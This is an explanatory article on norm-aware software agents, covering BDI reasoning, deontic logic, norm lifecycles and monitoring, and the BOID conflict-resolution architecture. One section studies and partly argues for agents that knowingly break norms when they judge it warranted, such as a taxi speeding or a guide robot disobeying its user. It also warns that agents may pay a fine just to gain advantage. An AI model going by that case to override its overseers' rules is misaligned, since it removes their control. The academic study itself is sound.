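# Norm-aware agents: how artificial agents reason about keeping and breaking norms

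## What is a norm-aware agent, and what must it decide?

A norm-aware agent is a computer program that explicitly represents rules of conduct, called norms, and considers them when choosing its goals and plans. "Agent" here means a program that observes its surroundings and pursues goals without step-by-step instruction, such as a bidder in an electronic market, the controller of a driverless taxi or a simulated commuter. A norm states what an agent must, must not or may do under given conditions. It often carries a sanction, which is a consequence imposed on an agent for violating the norm.

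The idea of a norm-aware agent comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which several agents, human or artificial, share an environment and pursue their own ends. A team that designs every agent in a system can write the coordination into the code. This isn't possible in open systems, which Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, describes as having varied and possibly untrustworthy participants whose goals may clash. The system's designers can't predict how these agents will behave or change their goals directly, so they have to use norms to influence the agents from outside. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) similarly distinguishes closed systems, which have a central design, from open ones, where each agent must interpret norms for itself.

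### The BDI agent and its cycle

Many norm-aware designs extend the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world and itself, and they may be wrong. Desires, called goals in most agent programming languages, are states of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. Intentions are the plans it has committed to. The agent usually selects its plans from a library supplied by its programmer. Each plan in the library has a goal that it serves, a context condition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a body of steps.

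Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, use the example of a commuter that wants to get to work. It has four plans: walk, if the distance is short; call a ride-sharing service; drive, if it has a car; or take public transport, which means going to the station, boarding the train, waiting for the destination and getting off. On one morning the reasoning cycle of such an agent might run like this:

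1. Observe. The agent finds that the car is not in the drive.
2. Update beliefs. It deletes the belief that it has a car and keeps the belief that the office is far away.
3. Choose goals. It has several things to do today, and getting to work comes first.
4. Select a plan. Walking and driving drop out, because their context conditions fail. The agent prefers the train to the ride-sharing service because the train is cheaper, and the train plan becomes its intention.
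5. Act. It carries out the next step and returns to the start. If it then learns that the line has closed, it can drop the plan and fall back on ride-sharing.

Nothing in this cycle refers to tickets. Winikoff and colleagues note that without the norm, their commuter boards the train without paying and does not know it is breaking a rule.

Norms could enter the cycle at more than one point, and the choice of goals is an obvious one. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg observed in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* that BDI models usually contained either desires or goals but not both, and so paid little attention to how a desire becomes a goal. This omission matters once an agent is also motivated by other things, such as obligations and norms. Their extended architecture represents desires, obligations and norms separately from goals, which leaves room for a step in which the agent decides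 what to pursue.

### What a norm contains

Norms come in three kinds, called deontic modalities. An obligation covers what an agent must do, a prohibition what it must not do, and a permission what it may do. Standard deontic logic formalizes these notions and can define prohibition and permission in terms of obligation. If O(p) means "p is obligatory", then O(¬p) means that p is prohibited, and ¬O(¬p) means that p is permitted, since there is no obligation to avoid it. An obligation to hold a ticket is therefore the same as a prohibition on lacking one. Criado Pacheco credits the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright with the first viable logic of this kind, which he published in 1951 and modelled on the logic of necessity and possibility.

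Permissions are useful where rules have exceptions, because a permission can cancel an obligation that would otherwise hold. Winikoff and colleagues leave them out of their method because permissions do not constrain anyone.

A modality alone does not make a usable norm. The agent also needs to know whom the norm binds, when, and at what price. A common format for this information is ADICO, which the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for describing human institutions. The letters stand for attributes, deontic, aim, condition and "or else". The norm "a passenger must have a valid ticket or pay a fine" has these five parts:

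| Part | Question it answers | Ticket norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom does it bind? | A passenger of public transport |
| Deontic | Must, must not or may? | Must |
| Aim | What action or state of affairs? | Have a valid ticket |
| Condition | When? | When riding public transport |
| Or else | What follows a violation? | Pay a fine |

The norm applies when both the attributes and the condition hold. Its aim is a state of affairs, having a ticket, rather than the action of buying one, so a passenger with a monthly pass complies without doing anything. The "or else" part usually contains a further norm, even though it looks like an action: a passenger who travelled without a ticket must pay the fine. This second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect because another obligation has been violated. It may need its own "or else" for passengers who refuse to pay, and the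 series stops only at a punishment that somebody can force on the violator.

The ticket norm regulates behaviour that could exist without it. Criado Pacheco separates such regulative norms from constitutive norms, which give facts an institutional meaning in the form "X counts as Y in context C". In her example, a ban on students speaking in an exam is regulative, while the rule that a session of solving exercises privately counts as an exam is constitutive. An agent may need the constitutive rule to tell that the ban applies to it. She also describes enforcement norms, which direct somebody to respond to a violation, such as a requirement that teachers fail students who spoke. On the railway, a rule that a QR code on a phone counts as a ticket would be constitutive, and an inspector's duty to issue fines would be an enforcement norm.

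### Preventing violations or punishing them

A railway can deal with fare-dodging by installing barriers that open only for a valid ticket, or by leaving the platform open and sending inspectors through the train. Barriers are a form of regimentation, which makes violations impossible, while inspectors are a form of enforcement, which leaves violations possible but detects and sanctions them. Similarly, a software platform can block a forbidden action, or it can execute the action, record it and charge the agent.

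Designers have built systems of both kinds. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) survey several in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. In ISLANDER, an early tool for specifying electronic institutions, agents take on roles and move through prescribed scenes, and they cannot violate norms. OperA, a framework for modelling organisations, lets each agent ignore the organisation's goals or even rebel against them. A designer who uses OperA therefore has to check whether the organisation can still reach its goals when some agents break the norms.

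Only enforcement gives an agent a decision to make. If an inspector might check tickets, the commuter has to compare a certain fare with a possible fine. If there is a barrier instead, it needs to know at most that it can't board without a ticket, which is an ordinary belief about the world.

### The case for knowing violation

In 1999, work on "deliberative normative agents" by Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum and others made the founding argument for letting agents decide whether to comply with norms. They argued that norms are useful in a society of agents, and that intelligent violation of norms can be useful too. An agent should therefore represent norms explicitly, be able to communicate and adopt them, and use them as meta-goals, which are goals about its own reasoning. Norms would then influence which goals and plans the agent generates and which of these it selects. Dignum had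 also sorted norms by their reach into private norms, contracts between agents and conventions of a whole society, and had sketched a BDI agent that could deal with all three. The 1999 proposal showed where norms should affect an agent's reasoning, but it gave no concrete procedure for deciding whether to comply, which much of the later work tries to supply.

In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a list of constraints that fits every situation exactly is feasible only in small controlled environments. Anywhere else, cases will arise that whoever wrote the norm did not foresee. Their examples include a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog whose user orders it forward at a green light while a car is running the red. The dog should obey its user,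 but obeying would put the user in front of the car, so an agent that can only comply would do harm by following its rules perfectly.

To break a norm only in the right cases, an agent has to know the norm, that its action breaks it, and what will follow. A taxi with no record of the speed limit will speed in an emergency, but it will also speed on every other trip. In Alechina, Dastani and Logan's account, norm-aware agents deliberate on goals, norms and sanctions before selecting a plan, and can violate a norm while accepting the sanction. Criado Pacheco reports that Castelfranchi later made the stronger claim that no organisation has succeeded without coordinated and systematic violation of its norms. The case for norm-aware agents does not depend on this sweeping claim about human history.

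Many engineers would instead build the program so that it cannot break its rules. A designer can inspect or even prove how such a program will behave, while an agent that weighs its options can weigh them badly, or weigh them well on behalf of the wrong party. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a taxi that speeds on an empty road simply to arrive sooner, because it expects to escape the fine or thinks the fine worth paying. The same ability lets a taxi speed for a dying passenger. Sanctions correct for this misuse only if somebody monitors the agents and sets the penalty sensibly. Agents ignore the norm if the penalty is too weak, and if it is absurdly harsh, the norm damages the society it was meant to help.

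Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, found that systems tended either to make prohibited actions unavailable or to give agents rules, which they followed by design or to avoid punishment. They argued that agents should also be able to reason about breaking norms.

The disagreement is about whether the designer in advance or the agent on the spot can better recognise an exception, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Regimentation is reasonable where the designer can foresee nearly every situation, legitimate exceptions are very rare and one violation could do lasting damage. An auction platform loses nothing by rejecting bids that arrive after the close, and a payment system should prevent clients from spending the same money twice. Norms that agents can break suit open or physical environments, where unforeseen cases are common and several authorities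 issue rules that may conflict. The two approaches also combine well. For example, a railway can lock the driver's cab but rely on inspectors to check tickets.

Slavkovik and colleagues warn that replacing norms with constraints in digital environments shared by people and software can infringe basic rights and make society less safe. Institutions are tempted to do this as soon as an activity moves online, because constraints are easier to impose there than in the physical world. Constraints also remove a source of information, since deliberate disobedience may be a sign of a bad rule. The researchers drew these conclusions from examples and did not test them in a running system.

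### Rules with exceptions

Some apparent violations are not violations at all, because the norm already has an exception for them. A common way to represent this is the defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or a known fact overrides it. The ticket norm and an exemption for small children, of the kind that Winikoff and colleagues discuss, can serve as an example:

- r1: a passenger must have a ticket.
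- r2: a passenger under five may travel without a ticket.
- Priority: r2 is stronger than r1.

Suppose the agent knows only that Ana is a passenger. Rule r1 applies and no rule opposes it, so the agent concludes that Ana must have a ticket. The agent then learns that Ana is four years old. Now r2 also applies and conflicts with r1. Because r2 has higher priority, the agent withdraws its conclusion. Classical logic does not allow this, because a new fact never removes an old conclusion. Without the priority, the agent would have no reason to prefer either rule.

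A programmer could get the same result by rewriting r1 to cover only passengers aged five and over. Winikoff and colleagues do much the same by putting the age limits in the definition of a paying passenger. This works well for a few exceptions. Defeasible rules become more attractive when exceptions are numerous or come from different authorities, because each exception can be added as a separate rule without changing the old ones. Even with defeasible rules, an agent may still need to violate a norm knowingly, because people can only write down exceptions they have thought of.

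### The decisions an agent faces

Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, say that an agent with explicit norms must be able to acquire and accept norms, determine when they are relevant, and decide whether to comply. Adding conflicts and the choice of means gives the commuter at the station five matters to settle.

1. Does the norm apply? The agent checks whether it is a paying passenger and whether it is about to ride. It may be unsure of the facts, or unsure whether the ticket on its telephone counts as valid.
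2. Does it accept the norm? A notice from the railway has an authority behind it. A stranger's remark that nobody may sit in the front carriage may not, and the agent can decline to treat it as a norm.
3. Does the norm conflict with anything? The queue at the ticket machine may be so long that the agent will miss the train, which sets the ticket norm against the goal of reaching work and perhaps against an employer's rule on punctuality. BOID, a design from the early 2000s, settles such clashes with a fixed order of priority among the agent's attitudes.
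4. Does it comply? The agent compares the fare with the likely fine and with anything else it cares about, such as its reputation or its support for public services.
5. How does it carry out the decision? Compliance may require an extra step, buying a ticket, at a point in the plan where tickets are on sale.

In practice, a later answer can reopen an earlier one. A commuter that ignores norms treats the train as free. Once it considers the fare and the fine, it may find that driving is cheaper. It then does not board the train, so the ticket norm never applies. Winikoff and colleagues treat changing plans in this way, adding steps to comply, and knowingly violating a norm as separate abilities, and they have programmed a commuter that has all three. If the agent rides without a ticket and an inspector catches it, it becomes obliged to pay the fine and must decide whether to comply with that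 obligation too.

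## How does an agent track whether a norm applies, is met or is broken?

A commuter that rides without a ticket on Monday and buys one on Tuesday has broken the ticket norm once and kept it once. To work out that it owes one fine, it needs a record of each journey as well as the norm. Researchers therefore distinguish a general norm from its norm instances. Each instance applies the norm to a particular agent and situation, and has its own start, deadline and end.

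Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, describes a norm as a sort of template that can produce any number of instances, and counts the norm as fulfilled only if every instance is. Suppose a conference requires its reviewers, which are software agents, to return a review of each paper they receive. A reviewer with three papers has three instances of the norm, and if it returns only two reviews, it has not fulfilled the norm. Knowing only this doesn't help the reviewer much, because it needs to know which review is missing and when it is due.

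### From a general norm to a concrete obligation

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, write a conditional obligation in four parts:

⟨c, O(i, o), d, s⟩

If condition c holds, agent i must bring about a state in which o is true before deadline d, or else incur sanction s. Reviewing is their own example. For reviewer r and paper 17, the norm looks like this:

⟨collecting & assigned(17, r), O(r, reviewed(17)), notify, blacklisted(r)⟩

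The reviewer must return its review before the conference starts notifying authors, or it goes on a blacklist that damages its reputation.

A concrete obligation comes into force only when c becomes true, which happens when the conference is collecting reviews and the chair assigns paper 17 to r. This step is called detachment. In this design, an "organisation", a software component that watches the environment and applies the norms, then sends the reviewer the tuple without its condition, which is already true: obligation(r, reviewed(17), notify, blacklisted(r)). The deadline "notify" corresponds to a clock time, such as 5 p.m. on Friday, so that the agent can schedule its work.

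Later, in Villata's special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), the same three researchers surveyed ways of specifying norms. In their survey, a detached obligation stays in force until the agent meets or violates it, even if c stops being true. This suits a seller who owes a receipt, since the obligation should continue after payment. But if the conference chair gives paper 17 to somebody else, the original reviewer would still owe the review. A designer can avoid this by adding a further condition that must stay true for the obligation to remain relevant.

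A conditional prohibition, ⟨c, F(i, p), d, s⟩, has the same structure, but agent i must avoid bringing about p before the deadline. An agent incurs the sanction each time it breaches a prohibition, but only once for missing an obligation's deadline. If a conference rejects papers of more than eight pages without review, an agent that submits three such papers gets three rejections.

### States to reach and states to maintain

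Returning a review is an achievement obligation, which requires the agent to reach a certain state at some point. A maintenance obligation requires a state to hold throughout a period. For example, a driver must stay out of the bus lanes while in the city. Panagiotidi treats prohibitions as maintenance obligations.

Achievement obligations need deadlines. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, point out that a seller who must hand over a receipt but has no deadline can always claim that she will do it later. A maintenance obligation, such as staying out of the bus lane, can do without a deadline because a single moment in the lane violates it. It does need an end point, such as leaving the city, or the driver will never be free of it.

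Achievement and maintenance obligations also conflict under different circumstances. An agent obliged to open a gate at some time and to close it at some time can do one after the other, but it can't keep the gate both open and closed all day. Standard deontic logic rules out being obliged both to p and to not-p. In Panagiotidi's formal results, this principle holds for maintenance obligations but fails for achievement obligations.

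### The life of an instance

Panagiotidi found no real consensus on which states a norm instance passes through. The table combines her list, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's treatment of deadlines, and the obligation states that Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) use in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*.

| State | Event that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Inactive | The condition has not yet come true, or the obligation has lost its point (the authors withdraw the paper) |
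| Active | The condition comes true and the obligation detaches |
| Fulfilled | The agent reaches the required state before the deadline |
| Violated | The deadline arrives first, or the agent does something forbidden |
| Expired | The deadline passes and the obligation ends with it |
| Repaired | The agent makes amends for a violation within the time allowed |
| Failed | The time for making amends runs out |

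An instance can be both violated and expired. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk contrast a baker who must deliver a wedding cake with a customer who must pay a bill. If both miss their deadlines, both have committed a violation. The baker's obligation ends because nobody wants the cake after the wedding, but the customer still has to pay. They record current obligations and past violations separately, so the baker's violation remains recorded after the obligation has ended.

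The agent also has to remember what happened earlier, because the current situation may not reveal a violation. When the conference starts notifying authors, it has stopped collecting reviews, so the condition c is false for every reviewer at the very moment of the breach. The survey in Villata's issue therefore defines violation over a history of states. An agent violates an obligation now if the following formula is true:

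d ∧ ¬o ∧ (c ∨ previously[(¬o ∧ ¬d) since (c ∧ ¬o ∧ ¬d)])

The formula is true when the deadline has arrived, the review is missing, and the condition either holds now or held at some earlier moment, with neither the review nor the deadline arriving in between. It refers only to the present and the past, so a monitor with a complete record can determine immediately whether it is true.

### A reviewer misses a deadline

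The conference norm, with some invented dates, shows the states in order. Suppose the organisers also rule that a reviewer missing the deadline must send the authors written comments within a week or lose its place on next year's committee.

- **Monday 2 March.** The conference begins collecting reviews. The reviewer has no papers yet, so the norm exists but has no active instance for it.
- **Wednesday 4 March.** The chair assigns papers 17 and 23 to the reviewer. Two obligations detach, both due at 5 p.m. on Friday 20 March.
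- **Thursday 12 March.** The reviewer returns its review of paper 23 and so fulfils that instance. The instance for paper 17 stays active.
- **Friday 20 March, 5 p.m.** Notification starts without a review of paper 17. The reviewer has violated this instance and goes on the blacklist. The latecomers' rule now applies, and a new obligation detaches: send comments by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 March.
- **Tuesday 24 March.** The reviewer sends its comments, which repairs the violation. If it had sent nothing by the 27th, the repair would have failed and the reviewer would have lost its place on the committee.

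The obligation to send comments is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the fare-dodger's duty to pay the fine. Its condition c is the violation of the first obligation, and Panagiotidi builds such norms the same way. The survey in Villata's issue gives the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days. If the customer misses that deadline, they must pay 5 per cent extra within 15 days, and if they miss that one too, 10 per cent extra within a month. On an invoice of €1,000, a customer who misses the first deadline can still settle for €1,050. An agent that stopped tracking the invoice after the first violation would overlook this and might owe €1,100.

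### Deadlines that move

In the reviewer's case the deadline is a fixed date, but many norms set a deadline relative to the event that triggers them, such as "within 10 minutes of the alarm". Hindriks and van Riemsdijk noticed a problem with these norms when the trigger persists or recurs. Suppose a fire alarm starts at 9:00 and people must leave the building within 10 minutes. At 9:05 the alarm is still ringing. If the norm detached again, the deadline would move to 9:15, and it would keep moving for as long as the alarm rang, so nobody would be late.

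Sometimes, however, the deadline ought to shift. If somebody announces over a loudspeaker at 9:00 that everyone must leave within 10 minutes, and repeats the announcement at 9:02, people can reasonably take the new deadline to be 9:12. No general rule covers both cases, so Hindriks and van Riemsdijk have the designer specify two relations between norms:

- *Blocking.* An active norm prevents another from detaching. The alarm norm blocks itself, so the deadline stays at 9:10.
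- *Cancelling.* A newly triggered norm removes an obligation that is already in force. The announcement norm cancels its own earlier obligation and sets a new deadline.

The relations can also hold between different norms. In one example, an obligation to prepare a lecture on time cancels an obligation to finish a paper. Blocking takes precedence over cancelling, and two different norms may not block or cancel each other. The researchers also forbid endless chains of shifts, such as a teacher continually renewing an order to be back in class within 10 minutes, which would in effect set no deadline.

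With these restrictions, any history of events provably determines exactly one set of obligations at each moment. Two observers who know the same norms and relations and see the same events must therefore agree on which obligations hold. They may still notice a violation late. For example, a monitor that checks at 45 minutes past each hour finds a breach of a 5 p.m. deadline only at 5:45.

### When the agent and the monitor disagree

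An agent tracks its obligations in order to choose what to do, while the system's monitor tracks them in order to impose sanctions. Panagiotidi warns that if the two define violation differently, the agent may find no violation when the monitor has found one.

Small differences in how norms are defined can change whether an agent detects a violation and how many it counts. In Panagiotidi's norms, a "maintenance condition" is the state that the agent must preserve, and losing it is a violation. In the language used by Yan and colleagues, the same term means the condition that keeps an obligation relevant, and losing it makes the obligation inactive. An agent that confused the two would mistake a violation for a release. The 2012 definition by Alechina and colleagues imposes a sanction for each breach of a prohibition. In their 2018 survey, a prohibition lapses after one breach unless its condition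 still holds and brings it back into force.

As a remedy, Panagiotidi defines each norm once and derives both the agent's reasoning and the monitor's rules from that definition. She specifies the role that the norm binds, the conditions for its activation, maintenance, discharge and repair, and a time limit for repair. In one of her examples, a norm that binds citizens becomes active when they drive, requires that they not cross a red light, and is discharged when they stop driving. A driver who violates it must repair the violation by paying a fine of 100 within 50 units of time. She translates the norm into linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "next", "always" and "until". The translation gives a monitor exact rules for when an instance of the norm is active, violated, discharged or failed, and a planner can use the same norm to compare courses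 of action.

The choice of logic limits how the system can track violations and repairs. Panagiotidi originally wanted a repaired instance to become active again, so that a driver who had paid the fine would still be bound by the norm for the rest of the trip. Linear temporal logic cannot express a cycle between two states, so in the formal version repair ends the instance. An instance also cannot register another violation while it is already violated, which matters if the driver runs a second red light before paying the fine for the first. She suggests that the system create another instance of the norm in such cases.

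Agents that share a definition may also have different information. Panagiotidi assumes the monitoring components work from one agreed account of the world, but lets each agent reason from its own. A reviewer whose clock runs slow could agree with the conference about what counts as late and still wrongly believe it was on time.

Monitors can also work without a formal definition. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a language model judges reports against agents. It receives the norms, the agent's recent actions and the reason for the report, and gives 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 for no violation. This method can cover norms that nobody has written in formal logic. But an agent cannot calculate in advance how the judge will score an action, and the judge may miss a breach that depends on earlier events.

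### Agents that sanction each other

Agents can monitor norms themselves, without a central authority. According to the literature review in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Natasha Alechina and others have shown that this monitoring can be perfect or nearly so, at no cost to the system, if the rules give agents the right incentives. Yan and colleagues also favour monitoring by agents, because central control becomes impractical in large distributed systems. Their language, NPL(s), extends an existing Normative Programming Language with explicit rules for sanctions.

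In the four-part obligation above, the sanction s is part of the norm. NPL(s) makes it a separate rule with its own condition. A norm can invoke this rule when an agent fulfils or fails to fulfil an obligation, so the same norm can have different consequences in different circumstances, and a sanction can be a reward. In one example, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to reach a goal and fails. Because she is not in an emergency, the sanction rule produces a fine of 20. Another norm multiplies the fine by 10 and gives a second agent, Bob, two seconds to charge her 200. If Bob fails, a further rule calls for his removal from the system.

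Yan and colleagues built the language into a BDI agent. An engine inside the agent detects violations and adds them to the agent's beliefs. Plans then evaluate each violation, using the agent's record of earlier sanctions and how well they worked, and carry out the sanction. Since these abilities are ordinary plans, a programmer can give them to only some agents.

Yan and colleagues programmed a case study based on myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yogurt and milk. An agent in charge of a filling station checks whether each bottle contains the right amount. If a valve agent's record falls below a threshold, the station agent tells it to adjust its estimate of the flow rate, and after three violations in a row it orders the valve to clean itself. After five in a row, the plant agent can stop sending orders to the station or ask a person to repair it. They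 classify all of these responses as punishments, but several would also remove the likely cause of the violation, such as a clogged valve.

The NPL(s) interpreter only works out which sanctions are due, so an agent or the environment has to apply them. In the case study, the researchers assumed that the responsible agents always apply them. They left trials on the real plant to future work.

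## How does the BOID architecture settle conflicts between obligations and desires?

An agent that knows which obligations are in force may still want to do something else, or may already have other plans. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) presents an agent design for this situation. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, so it adds obligations to the three attitudes of a BDI agent. The design is meant for an agent with more input than it can act on. The agent's main problem is to choose which desires and obligations to follow, and it works out how to achieve them later.

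Each of the four attitudes is a separate component that holds defeasible rules of the form a → w. The meaning of a rule depends on its component. As a belief rule, "rain → wet streets" means that the agent believes the streets are wet if it is raining. As an obligation rule, "ride → ticket" means that the agent must have a ticket if it rides. A rule with "true" on the left has no condition. The intention component holds prior intentions, or commitments from earlier rounds of deliberation.

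### Fifteen kinds of conflict and six kinds of agent

A conflict can arise within one component or between any two, three or four of them, which makes 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 15 types. Broersen and colleagues give an everyday example of each, including these:

- *Obligations alone.* The agent must be honest and must be polite, but an honest answer would be impolite.
- *Obligation and intention.* The agent must see its mother-in-law this weekend, but already plans to go to a conference.
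- *Obligation and desire.* The agent wants to smoke in its office, which is in a non-smoking area.
- *Belief and desire.* The agent wants a long vacation, but believes it can't get time off work.

BOID settles conflicts between its four components by ranking them. There are 24 possible rankings, and each is an agent type. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, and call agents with these rankings realistic. An agent that ranked desires above beliefs would conclude that it is going on vacation even though it believes it has no time off. The philosopher Richmond Thomason, whose logic of beliefs and desires influenced BOID, called this wishful thinking.

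The name of each type lists the components from strongest to weakest:

| Type | Intentions against obligations and desires | Obligations against desires |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Stable: intentions override both | Social |
| BIDO | Stable: intentions override both | Selfish |
| BOID | Intentions override desires only | Social |
| BDIO | Intentions override obligations only | Selfish |
| BODI | Open-minded: both override intentions | Social |
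| BDOI | Open-minded: both override intentions | Selfish |

"Simple-minded" is another name for stable. Intentions rank high in a stable agent to keep it from changing course whenever a new desire or obligation appears. If a stable agent intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it must visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. This holds even for the social BIOD type, because "social" means only that obligations override desires. The names also vary between papers. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) calls an agent stable if its intentions override its desires, so BOID also counts as stable under that definition.

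### How the agent builds an extension

A function ρ (rho) gives every rule a number, and a lower number means a higher priority. In a BIOD agent, every belief rule has a lower number than every intention rule, and so on down the order. The agent then calculates an extension, which is the set of conclusions it reaches by applying rules until no more can be applied:

1. Start with the observations. Unlike beliefs, these can't be overridden.
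2. Find the applicable rules. A rule a → w is applicable if a is in the current set and ¬w is not.
3. Apply the one with the lowest ρ, which means adding w to the set.
4. Add everything that follows logically from the enlarged set.
5. Feed the result back to step 2. Stop at a fixed point, where no rule adds anything new.

The agent returns to step 2 after each addition, so it checks its belief rules again whenever it adopts an intention, obligation or desire. For example, it works out what it believes would follow from visiting its mother before it considers the next rule.

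The 2001 definition needs a small repair because a rule that the agent has already applied still meets both conditions in step 2. The agent would keep choosing the rule with the lowest ρ and never apply any other. Dastani and van der Torre's version avoids this by also requiring that w is not yet in the set. The derivations below include this requirement.

### The conference hotel

The example that involves all four components concerns a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go, and is obliged not to spend too much. It can stay within its budget by combining a cheap flight with a better hotel, or an expensive flight with a cheap hotel. It wants the better hotel, but knows that a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. In rules, this becomes:

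- b1: true → expensive ticket
- b2: ¬overspend → ¬cheap hotel ∧ ¬expensive ticket
- b3: ¬overspend → cheap hotel ∧ expensive ticket
- i1: true → conference
- o1: conference → ¬overspend
- d1: true → ¬cheap hotel

With no observations, a social agent (BIOD) and a selfish agent (BIDO) reason as follows:

| Step | BIOD | BIDO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b1 adds "expensive ticket" | b1 adds "expensive ticket" |
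| 2 | i1 adds "conference" | i1 adds "conference" |
| 3 | o1 adds "¬overspend" | d1 adds "¬cheap hotel" |
| 4 | The ticket rules out b2, so b3 adds "cheap hotel" | o1 adds "¬overspend" |
| 5 | The cheap hotel rules out d1, and the agent stops | The ticket rules out b2, the better hotel rules out b3, and the agent stops |

The social agent goes to the conference on an expensive ticket, stays in a cheap hotel and keeps to its budget. Broersen and colleagues report this result, but it does not follow from their printed rules. Their b2 and b3 have the hotels the wrong way round, pairing the cheap hotel with the cheap ticket and the better hotel with the expensive one. With those rules, both agent types produce the same extension, in which the agent stays in the better hotel. The rules above follow the English description instead.

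Even after this correction, the selfish agent's result differs from the published one. Broersen and colleagues list the conference, the expensive ticket and the better hotel, but the definition also yields "¬overspend", because nothing in the set stops o1 from applying at step 4. The agent therefore adopts the goal of staying within budget along with a flight and a hotel that exceed it.

This happens because BOID applies rules only from left to right. Rules b2 and b3 give the consequences of keeping to the budget, but no rule lets the agent infer that an expensive ticket and a better hotel amount to overspending. Adding the belief rule "expensive ticket ∧ ¬cheap hotel → overspend" would solve the problem, because the selfish agent would then conclude after step 3 that it is overspending, which would block o1.

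Dastani and van der Torre's later example has belief rules in both directions. An agent going to Washington must take a cheap room but wants to stay near the conference. It believes that a cheap room won't be near, and that a room nearby won't be cheap. The social agent takes a cheap room further away, the selfish one takes an expensive room nearby, and neither keeps a goal that it can't achieve. (The priority numbers printed beside the rules put the desire above the obligation, which would make even the "social" agent selfish. The published derivation follows the label rather than the numbers.)

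A programmer can easily forget to add the reverse of a rule, and the result may be worse than overspending. *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)* (Broersen, 2020) describes a BIOD agent, which ranks intentions above obligations and obligations above desires. The agent intends to go to a party. If it goes, it must drink with friends and wants to drive. It also intends not to drink if it drives. The agent first adds "party" to its set of conclusions, then "drink", because obligations come before desires, and then "drive". Its intention not to drink becomes relevant only after "drive" is added, and by then "drink" is in the set and blocks it. The agent therefore drinks and drives, even though its intentions have the higher rank. Broersen suggests that the missing step is contrapositive reasoning, from "if I drive, I won't drink" to "if I drink, I won't drive". He adds a question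 mark to his own verdict that BOID goes wrong here.

### Several extensions and a choice between them

If ρ gives every rule a different number, the agent always arrives at one extension. But designers may not want to rank every rule, and an agent may have no reason to prefer one obligation to another. When several applicable rules share the lowest number, the agent makes a separate copy of the set for each rule and continues from every copy.

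Dastani and van der Torre illustrate this with an agent that believes it is in a non-smoking area. It intends to smoke, but it also intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas. If the second intention ranks higher, there is only one extension, in which the agent doesn't smoke. If the two intentions rank equally, there is also an extension in which it smokes.

Broersen and colleagues explain why an agent shouldn't settle each conflict as soon as it finds one, even though doing so would avoid this branching. They use a case that Frank Dignum and others published in 2000. Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but he can't do both. A norm also requires Al to tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do Bob's task. If Al considers only the two clashing obligations, he overlooks this third one, which takes effect only when he decides not to do Bob's task. Warning Bob may matter more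 than the task itself, because the task may be trivial, while failing to warn him would make Al look unreliable.

In BOID, the two tasks can be obligations of equal rank, with a further rule "¬Bob's task → tell Bob". Given the belief that the tasks exclude each other, Al gets two extensions:

- {Bob's task, ¬Chris's task}
- {Chris's task, ¬Bob's task, tell Bob}

Al can now compare two complete courses of action, and the duty to warn Bob appears in the one where it arises.

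An additional component then ranks the extensions and sends the best one to a planner. If the planner can't find a feasible plan, the component sends the next best. The chosen extension supplies the prior intentions for the next round of deliberation. Broersen and colleagues list six ways to rank the extensions, such as choosing at random, preferring the extension with more beliefs or more desires, and preferring the one that overlaps most with the others. They say that all six have drawbacks, that the agent must choose something anyway, and that how to rank extensions needs further research.

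None of the options would help Al much. He needs to weigh the value of each task and the harm to his reputation, and BOID's rules contain no such quantities. Counting obligations could mislead him. The second extension meets two and the first only one, but the extra obligation exists only because Al has let Bob down.

### The cost of a fixed order

Agent types are easy to understand, and a designer can choose one without foreseeing every situation. But ranking whole components ignores how much is at stake. The driverless taxi from the first section should exceed the speed limit for a passenger with a medical emergency, but not merely to arrive sooner. If the speed limit is an obligation and getting the passenger to hospital is a desire, a social taxi will never speed to the hospital, while a selfish one will speed there but also whenever it wants to save a few minutes. Making the hospital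 trip an obligation avoids this, but then two obligations conflict, and the agent type can't settle that conflict.

Dastani and van der Torre recognised that an agent may prefer some of its obligations to some of its desires, and other desires to other obligations. They suggested splitting each component into smaller ones and ranking those, but did not develop the idea. Smaller components would let the taxi rank "save the passenger" above the speed limit and "arrive early" below it. However, the designer would have to make many more of these judgements in advance, which would remove much of the convenience of having six types.

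Broersen and colleagues also mentioned attaching gains and losses to the rules, as in decision theory. Their general architecture would allow this, since a component can contain any mechanism that produces the right outputs, including one that maximises expected utility. The version they built used plain rules in Prolog. One program followed the ρ values and produced a single extension, while another used the four-letter ranking and could backtrack to find alternatives. The researchers wrote these programs to try out agent types on the paper's examples, the largest of which has six rules. Such small examples can't show how an agent would perform with hundreds of rules, or whether a social BOID agent gets better results than a selfish one.

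### Later versions

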